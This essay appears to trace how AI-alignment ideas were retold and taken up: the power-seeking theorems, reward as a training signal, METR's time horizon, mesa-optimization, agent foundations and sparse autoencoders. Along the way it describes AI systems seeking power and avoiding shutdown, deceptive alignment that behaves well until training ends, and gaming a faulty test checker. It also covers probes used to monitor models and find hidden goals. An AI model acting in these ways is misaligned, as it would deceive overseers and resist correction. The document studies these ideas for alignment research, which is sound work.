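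On AXRP in September 2021, Turner himself used *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to argue about how to build AI. Asked why he thought maximizing an objective was a bad way to produce a safe system, he said his view leaned on the paper. This use is reasonable if the system does maximize an objective, but the theorems don't establish whether trained systems do.

Other researchers cited Turner and colleagues' paper for broader claims. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites it for the statement that optimizing a learned proxy can encourage power-seeking. It explains a few sentences later that "optimising" there means running a search such as stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, and not finding the best possible policy. The word "can" keeps the claim modest, but the citation still uses a result about optimal policies in a discussion of training.

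In a dispute over Jannes Elstner's explainer of the power-seeking theorems, a critic objected that the theorems average over many agents with different goals, which tells us little about any one of them. Elstner replied that the critic's own summary had missed the most important part, the proof of power-seeking in the appendix of a later paper. It is hard to call this a summarizer's mistake, since both people had read the mathematics and disagreed about what mattered in it. The theorems became prominent enough in arguments about existential risk that a philosopher devoted a paper to their limits, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

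Turner also corrected his own reasoning. In a forum discussion, Richard Ngo had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Ngo argued that an optimal policy was therefore a different kind of thing from a skilled agent, and that studying one could mislead people about the other. Turner defended the work as a simplified first step. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems revealed something interesting about the goals an AI uses internally when it plans, though not about optimal policies for a reward function.

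Follow-up research tried to close the gap between the theorems and real systems. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing the goal given to a decision-making process changes where it ends up. A process can have this property even if it makes many mistakes. If it can be directed to any of a thousand outcomes and only one is shutdown, most goals will lead it to an outcome other than shutdown.

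*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) goes further and considers what an agent might do in a situation that did not come up in training. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour during training, so we can't tell from the training data which one the agent has learned. If one of these goals makes shutdown attractive in the new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep visiting produces a goal that fits the training data just as well but favours staying on. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, whereas at a discount rate of 0.99 a reward collected at every step adds up to 100 times a single reward. The swap works for more goals when the agent is more patient.

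This is much closer to what people thought the 2019 paper showed. But counting goals still doesn't show which ones training tends to produce. If training strongly favours a few simple goals, the thousands of others that also fit the data may hardly matter. Some later research therefore tried to find conditions under which the retelling would be true.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued against the idea that an AI trained with rewards will want reward. His own earlier paper shows how natural that idea was. To draw out the implications of their theorems, he and his colleagues had asked readers to imagine an intelligent real-world agent that "optimizes average reward for some objective". LessWrong's squiggle maximizer entry also treats reward and utility as the same thing, describing intelligence as the ability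 to maximize a "reward/utility function". A utility function describes what an agent wants, while a reward is a number that developers use in training.

Turner argued that rewards "chisel" habits of thought into a system. Imagine a robot that can either pick up a piece of trash or walk past it. In one of the simplest training methods, its tendency to pick up trash is a number z, and z = 0 gives it an even chance of doing so. After it picks some up, the update is

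change in z = learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

where p is the probability it gave to the action it took. If the reward and the learning rate are both 1, z rises by 0.5 and the robot will pick up trash about 62% of the time. With a reward of 0, nothing changes. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the behaviour, but the robot doesn't need to observe it or know that it exists. After many such updates, it may be good at recognizing trash and inclined to put it away without having any interest in reward.

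If Turner is right, developers should not assume that an agent's goal is whatever the reward function measures. They would need to ask what kinds of thinking each reward reinforces. This is fairly close to the point Yudkowsky says the paperclips were meant to illustrate, since in both cases training can produce a goal that differs from the one the developers wrote down.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would often do better in training by choosing actions it expected to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose a coding system faces 100 problems, and on five of them a faulty automatic checker rewards only a wrong answer. A system that always tries to solve the problem can earn 95 rewards, while one that works out what the checker rewards can earn all 100. Over time, training should favour the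 second system.

The main disagreement is about whether training would find that strategy. Reward can reinforce only what a system has done, so a system that never submits an answer designed to satisfy the checker is never rewarded for one. Turner's argument is strongest for simple agents that have no information about how they are graded, and weaker for a language model that was trained on a lot of text about automatic tests and can infer that one is being used.

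Ngo thought Turner had made a good point but put it far too strongly. Ngo had reached a similar conclusion some time earlier, and believed fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. If Ngo was right, the essay's title may have exaggerated both Turner's view and the view he was attacking. A later writer on the Alignment Forum agreed with the essay but restated it more narrowly, as a claim about policies trained with current reinforcement learning methods.

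Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" makes a more qualified claim than its title. Turner wrote that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", which leaves room for an agent to want reward as a means to something else or as one goal among several. Someone who knows only the title could conclude that reward-seeking is impossible, or even that the choice of reward hardly matters, although Turner thought that rewards shaped everything the agent learned. The update rule also supports a weaker conclusion than Turner's, since it shows that a trained agent need not want reward but doesn't rule out that it will.

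There is little evidence of how newsletters or podcasts passed the slogan on, so this is mainly a case of researchers reading one another on forums. It is also unclear whether later work followed the slogan or the full argument. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* is compatible with both, because it treats optimization as something the training process does, regardless of the resulting system's goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* still describes an agent's possible goals as reward functions, because it builds on the earlier theorems. When that work appeared on LessWrong, Turner objected that this language made readers worse at reasoning about real trained systems, and said the problem was largely his own fault.

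### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. People often shorten its results to "AI can now do two-hour tasks". This summary leaves out the success rate, and many readers will not realize that two hours is how long the tasks take skilled humans.

METR's method has four main steps:

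1. People with relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time.

We can write a curve of this kind as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

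where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off. If h is two hours and k is 1, the system succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to work four times out of five should therefore think of it as a half-hour system. An employer who heard that it could "do" two-hour tasks would probably expect fewer failures.

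The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long people take to do a task. An AI might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or spend all night failing at it, and METR has explained that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. The human time also depends on who does the task, because someone new to a piece of software can take much longer than its maintainer.

METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Much of a normal working day involves unclear requests, other people and projects that go back years, so a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a day. An average success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks could also mean either that a system succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest.

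In the 2025 paper, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have far longer horizons, but these need the same qualifications. A summary could keep the main ones by saying that a model "succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours".

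### Where the changes came from

Summarizers probably changed the paperclip story more than anyone else did. Neither Bostrom's paper nor Yudkowsky's 2003 message has a factory owner who asks for paperclips, and people seem to have added one because it made the story easier to tell. But the claim that summarizers also replaced a lesson about inner alignment depends largely on Yudkowsky's later recollections. The dispute is partly about which lesson is more useful, and renaming the concept did not settle that.

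Much of the change in the meaning of the power-seeking theorems began with their authors. "Optimal" has a precise meaning in the paper's title, but a reader from outside the field could easily take it to mean "very good". The paper's discussion also encourages readers to apply the results to real agents. Better access to the authors probably would not have prevented the confusion, given Shah and Filan's involvement and the fact that Turner himself later decided he had been thinking about the question in the wrong way.

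Turner's title is the obvious source of the oversimplification in the reward case. Christiano, however, was responding to the argument itself. He and Turner disagreed about what training would find, so even an accurate summary of the essay would not have resolved their dispute.

Shortening is enough to explain how METR's result changed, and the paper's title had already dropped the 50%. This would be the easiest of the four to fix, since a writer needs to add only the success rate, the type of task and whose time METR measured. No added detail would make the power-seeking theorems apply to trained systems, because that depends on research nobody had done when the paper came out.

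## Alignment ideas that gained or lost attention

Showing that a newsletter or podcast led researchers to take up or drop an idea is harder than showing that a retelling changed the idea. Researchers who read about an idea in a digest often also heard about it from colleagues, mentors and funders. Dates help a little, because a podcast can't have started a trend that was already under way when it came out. They help less when the coverage came first, since the editor may have picked an idea that was going to spread anyway.

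### Mesa-optimization and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, released by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues in June 2019, defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that do well on some objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a neural network, but the trained network usually isn't one. For example, an image classifier makes few mistakes because of its training, but it doesn't search for anything when it labels a photo.

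Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a network that did search, for example by comparing plans. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, its own objective the mesa-objective, and the training algorithm the base optimizer. Inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base optimizer's objective. In the most worrying case they described, deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer with a different objective works out that it is in training and behaves well until training ends.

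The Alignment Newsletter covered the paper on 24 June, less than three weeks after the preprint appeared. Two other well-known retellings came much later, in February 2021, when Miles released a video about mesa-optimizers and inner alignment and Filan interviewed Hubinger about the paper on AXRP.

By then the meaning of "inner alignment" had already drifted. Originally, only a mesa-optimizer could have an inner alignment problem, but many people used the term for any trained system that ends up with the wrong goal, whether or not the system is itself an optimizer. Hubinger tried to clear this up in a forum post in November 2020, three months before the video and the interview, so neither of those can have started the confusion. He kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the broader problem. Even so, in 2021 the Alignment Newsletter defined inner alignment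 as "robustly optimizing that reward function", with no mention of a learned optimizer, though Shah warned readers that the terms were imprecise.

Experiments then changed the vocabulary again. In May 2021, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues posted a preprint about agents that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. The researchers called this a failure of objective robustness in the preprint, but goal misgeneralization in the version that appeared at ICML in 2022. Shah and other researchers at DeepMind used the new term in a paper that October.

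Goal misgeneralization happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal that fitted the training data. Researchers can see it in a system's behaviour. Finding a mesa-optimizer is much harder, because they would have to show that a network is carrying out a search internally. This is a good scientific reason, unrelated to media coverage, to use the term "goal misgeneralization" instead.

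The CoinRun preprint came out only three months after the video and the interview, so they probably didn't inspire it. The 2019 newsletter is harder to rule out as an influence, but Hubinger and colleagues had also posted their paper in instalments on the Alignment Forum, where many of the newsletter's technical readers could have found it without the newsletter. Shah, who had learned about the problem by reading the original paper, later helped write one of the goal misgeneralization papers. Hubinger also mentored fellows in the early rounds of MATS, which gave some newcomers a more direct reason to work on inner alignment.

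The video may have mattered more to people who joined later. It teaches the 2019 vocabulary, and Filan's respondents often recommended Miles's videos to newcomers. If newcomers kept writing about mesa-optimizers after established researchers had switched to goal misgeneralization, that would suggest the video influenced them. Monthly counts of each term in papers and forum posts, with a separate count for first-time authors, would show whether this happened.

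### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is an attempt to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to make decisions. Textbook decision theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game's world and could in principle know all its rules. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and is far too small to hold a complete model of it. It may also need to predict its own future behaviour.

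*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, is one of the programme's best-known results. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't represent someone who is 10% confident that the billionth digit of pi is a 7. *Logical Induction* describes a process that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. If people could bet at those probabilities, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

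MIRI, the programme's main sponsor, set out a research agenda in 2014, and its researchers published the *Embedded Agency* series in late 2018. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep results from its newer lines of research private by default. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year.

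Thin coverage is a weak explanation for the programme's smaller share of attention. Shah skipped much of the work because he found it hard to follow, but anyone could read it on the Alignment Forum. His newsletter had also stopped 18 months before MIRI changed its strategy. Better summaries might still have brought in a few more people, since *Embedded Agency* did better in Filan's survey with people already working on alignment than with newcomers.

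The difficulty of agent foundations research can explain why few people summarized it and why few joined it. But the mathematics was just as hard in 2016, so difficulty alone can't explain a decline. It may have mattered more once newcomers had an alternative. After ChatGPT's release, a programmer could start an experiment on a language model within weeks, while agent foundations still required months of study.

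MIRI's change of direction fits the dates better, because it removed jobs as well as attention. The growth of the rest of the field probably mattered at least as much. If agent foundations had kept producing 20 papers a year while the rest of the field grew from 80 to 980, its share would have fallen from 20% to 2% without anybody leaving. Rapid progress in AI contributed to both changes, since it made MIRI more pessimistic and gave other researchers new systems to study.

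Agent foundations research continues on a small scale at teams such as Dovetail, whose hiring Alex Altair described to Transformer. If small teams like this mostly take on people they already know, a podcast could interest many listeners in the subject but lead very few of them to work on it.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 4 October 2023) argued that individual neurons are the wrong unit for understanding a network because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the vision model Inception v1, for instance, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons might store each concept as an overlapping pattern across many neurons.

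A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the list of neuron activations x from one point in a model, converts it into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are called latents, and training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes many latents being active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder might have 64,000 latents for a layer of 4,000 neurons, with only about 50 active on any one word. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept.

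The 2023 experiment used a tiny model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 21 May 2024) reported that the method also found interpretable concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of Claude with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the model kept bringing up the bridge.

Popular accounts were enthusiastic. In late November 2023, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* joked that Anthropic "claims to have gazed inside an AI and seen its soul", though its author also warned that he might only barely understand the paper. After the Golden Gate demonstration, *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with guests from the interpretability company Goodfire, called SAEs a "powerful tool" that people were already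 starting to use to monitor and steer models.

But Anthropic had committed to the method before most of this coverage. It hired ten people for its interpretability team during 2023, and in a 2024 update it said the team's 17 members held a significant fraction of the jobs in the area. With so few jobs, one company's choice of method could redirect much of the field without help from newsletters. The Alignment Newsletter can't have contributed, since its last issue came out more than a year before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

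### The weak results

Doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were public by 2024. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that SAEs reconstructed activations badly. When researchers replaced a model's activations with the reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability didn't realize this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. The comment has 90 points on LessWrong, so many forum readers could have seen it.

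On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They chose a task that matters outside interpretability, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. A common tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The team compared ordinary probes with sparse ones that could use only a few SAE latents. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, including some with new jailbreaks. If latents matched real concepts, the sparse probes should have been less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

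The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe using one autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe handled familiar kinds of prompt well but did clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also got worse when the team gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The autoencoders did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless training prompts had different formatting.

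Smith and colleagues decided to stop prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They based this on several disappointing projects, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could match SAEs on a range of tasks. In a forum post about that paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare with. Smith and colleagues' assessment and the 2025 paper are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

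Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the DeepMind experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier, because the labelled examples used to train a classifier already contain enough information. He thought the results should lower people's confidence in interpretability generally, and suggested that a fairer test would have a person inspect the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use. Nanda replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the change, and that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

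The debate over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) continues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. At the same conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but very good for discovering new ones. This would explain why both the good and the bad results hold up.

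### Did the good news travel faster?

The DeepMind post's negative results spread quickly within the field. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, praising it for reporting such results with well-judged confidence, and the forum's podcast feed carried a narration of almost an hour. The narrator warned that the post contained 31 pieces of mathematical notation and might be difficult to follow, but the main negative finding came within the first three minutes.

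Nanda, who co-wrote the post, simplified its position in an interview the day after it appeared. Asked whether the team had given up on SAEs, Nanda answered "Basically", to laughter, and then began to explain the background, according to the transcript of *White-box Methods for AI Control*. In the post, the team had written more carefully that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs".

The digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* included both favorable and unfavorable results about SAEs. Its February 2025 edition covered a finding that SAEs of different sizes do not learn one standard set of concepts. The March edition listed SAEs among the most effective tools for finding an AI system's hidden goals. Marks, who had worked on the hidden-goals study, pointed out that a simple search of the training data also did well in it, and the digest did list data analysis alongside SAEs. The digest's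 format could also exclude unfavorable results. *Paper Highlights November 24* covered only papers and excluded posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. By February the digest covered "primarily" papers, which left some room for exceptions. Smith and colleagues had published a post because they didn't think their results were a good fit for a paper. Other teams may do the same with disappointing results, and a papers-only digest would then give readers too favorable an impression even if its editor had no preference for good news.

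*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a success in 2024, was still drawing attention outside the field two years later. It appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, and on 29 May the podcast *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026) explained it to listeners. An AI-generated news item, *Stanford and Harvard Researchers Publish Significant AI Safety Paper on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described it as a new paper from the two universities in collaboration with Anthropic. The paper lists Anthropic as its authors' only affiliation, and the news item cites Reddit as its only source.

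| Development | Published | Later account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs work on a tiny model | 4 October 2023 | Astral Codex Ten | About eight weeks |
| SAEs work on Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 May 2024 | The 2026 podcast | Two years |
| SAEs find no standard set of concepts | February 2025 | *AI Safety at the Frontier* | A few weeks |
| SAEs do worse than linear probes | 26 March 2025 | Nanda's interview | One day |
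| DeepMind's team changes strategy | 1 December 2025 | Transformer | Less than a week |

The table is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that digests and podcasts pass on successes and ignore failures. These examples do not show that bad news generally spreads faster, because a blogger needs more time to explain a difficult paper to the public than a researcher needs to answer a question on stage, and many other accounts of the 2024 paper appeared long before the podcast.

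Changes to courses are harder to date because organizers can revise an exercise without announcing it. ARENA had a direct connection to the research through Callum McDougall, who wrote much of its interpretability material and co-wrote both *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the DeepMind post.

The fall in interest seems to have started with researchers' own experiments, and laboratory decisions then reinforced it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the last item in the table, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and were working on particular safety problems instead. The post has 151 points on LessWrong. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) then reported that probes on a model's activations were now used in safety systems for leading models, with new papers from Anthropic and DeepMind.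 Smith and colleagues had suggested ten months earlier that linear probes, which take little compute, could do this sort of monitoring. Anthropic's leadership remained publicly optimistic about interpretability as a whole. In an essay a month after Nanda and Smith's DeepMind post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could succeed at it before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

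### The return to individual neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thought he and others had misread it. When he retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to be responding to a V shape found in both.

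Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions of its activity. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He called the new audits preliminary and explained that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and how much weight weak activations get. He had taken the number out of a draft but put it back because early reviewers felt lost without one.

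Sina Tech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), published the next day, stated in its title that the functions of 90% of neurons could be explained. The title left out the poles, the thresholds and the fact that the estimate came from a single model. By 20 October, International Business Times UK was also covering the essay, and it reported Nanda's disagreement. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news site's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, also quoted sceptics. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far.

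The essay popularized a change that others had already begun. In November 2025 the research group Transluce had shown that small circuits of neurons could describe a model's behaviour accurately. Anthropic's work appeared less than six weeks after the essay. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Cammarata's 90% measures something different, so neither figure confirms the other, but both suggest that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than people had thought. In Part 2, neurons chosen with no extra training detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's linear probes, which are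 also trained on labelled examples, similarly outperformed SAEs.

One later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), does seem to be a reaction to Goodfire's claims. It applied a test from Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, to 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model needed on each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the full explanation might still be far too long for anyone to read. The study's next step is to test the 90% claim directly. Citation counts would take months to show this kind of uptake, but the researchers were responding to the essay and paper themselves, and press coverage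 may have played no part.

Anthropic's plans have not followed the excitement about the essay. On 3 December, seven weeks after it came out, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that over the past year the team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely, and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. The team needed to explain misbehaviour in current models, and worried that the models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing. A viral essay can change what people discuss within days, but it affects a large team's agenda much less than the problems the team has to deal with.

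### What a diffusion study would need

A proper study of how coverage affects the spread of ideas would follow many ideas from first publication. It should start with a list of everything published in a given period, compiled before anyone checks what became famous. Mesa-optimization, agent foundations and sparse autoencoders are all well known, so we can't learn from their histories how many ideas received generous coverage but didn't spread.

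The researchers would need a date for every newsletter item, podcast, video, narration and course reading about each idea. They should record whether the idea was the main subject or a passing mention, and whether the coverage was favourable. They would also need dates for talks, job advertisements, grants and changes in mentors' projects, or they might credit a podcast with the effect of a hiring round.

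Estimating the effect of coverage requires comparing each covered idea with a similar one that the same outlets left out. A good match would have appeared in the same month, on a similar topic, from a team of similar standing, and would have attracted about as much interest in its first few days. If new projects on the covered ideas rose from four a month to ten, while projects on their matches rose from four to seven, coverage would account for at most three of the six extra projects. Three would be an overestimate if the covered ideas had been growing faster before the coverage.

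The "Curated and Popular" podcast feed carries every LessWrong post with at least 125 karma. A post with 124 karma is probably about as good as one with 126, so researchers could compare posts just above and below the threshold to estimate the feed's effect. They would need to know when each post crossed it, because karma keeps changing and the narration itself may attract votes. Posts with at least 30 karma also go into a second feed, so the comparison would measure only the added benefit of the more selective one.

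The Alignment Newsletter's break in the first half of 2022 could help test whether its summaries brought papers more attention. Shah stopped for reasons unrelated to the quality of that spring's papers. He could mark the papers from those months that he would have summarized, ideally without seeing how much attention they later received. Researchers could then compare them with the papers he did summarize in 2021, much as Phillips used the newspaper strike. The sample would be small, and the comparison would be most reliable for the first few months after each paper came out, because ChatGPT's release that November changed what the whole field worked on.

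Citations are a particularly poor measure of uptake for ideas that are losing support. Every paper that criticizes SAEs is likely to cite *Towards Monosemanticity*, so its citation count can keep rising while researchers abandon the method. A team that drops a line of work may leave no citation. It would be better to count how many MATS projects in each round train an SAE, how many use linear probes, and how many researchers switch from one to the other. For inner alignment, people measuring uptake could record which term new authors use and whether their experiments test for internal search or only for bad behaviour. For agent foundations, they should count the people working on the subject as well as its share of papers, so that growth in other subjects isn't mistaken for decline in this one.

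MATS and ARENA could also ask applicants, while the memory is fresh, where they first came across the idea behind their proposed project, what they read next and who encouraged them to pursue it. A year later, they could ask the same people what they were working on. The answers would be imperfect, as they were when BlueDot Impact applicants answered vaguely with "LinkedIn", but they could distinguish people who chose a topic after hearing a podcast from those who heard it after a mentor had already chosen the topic.
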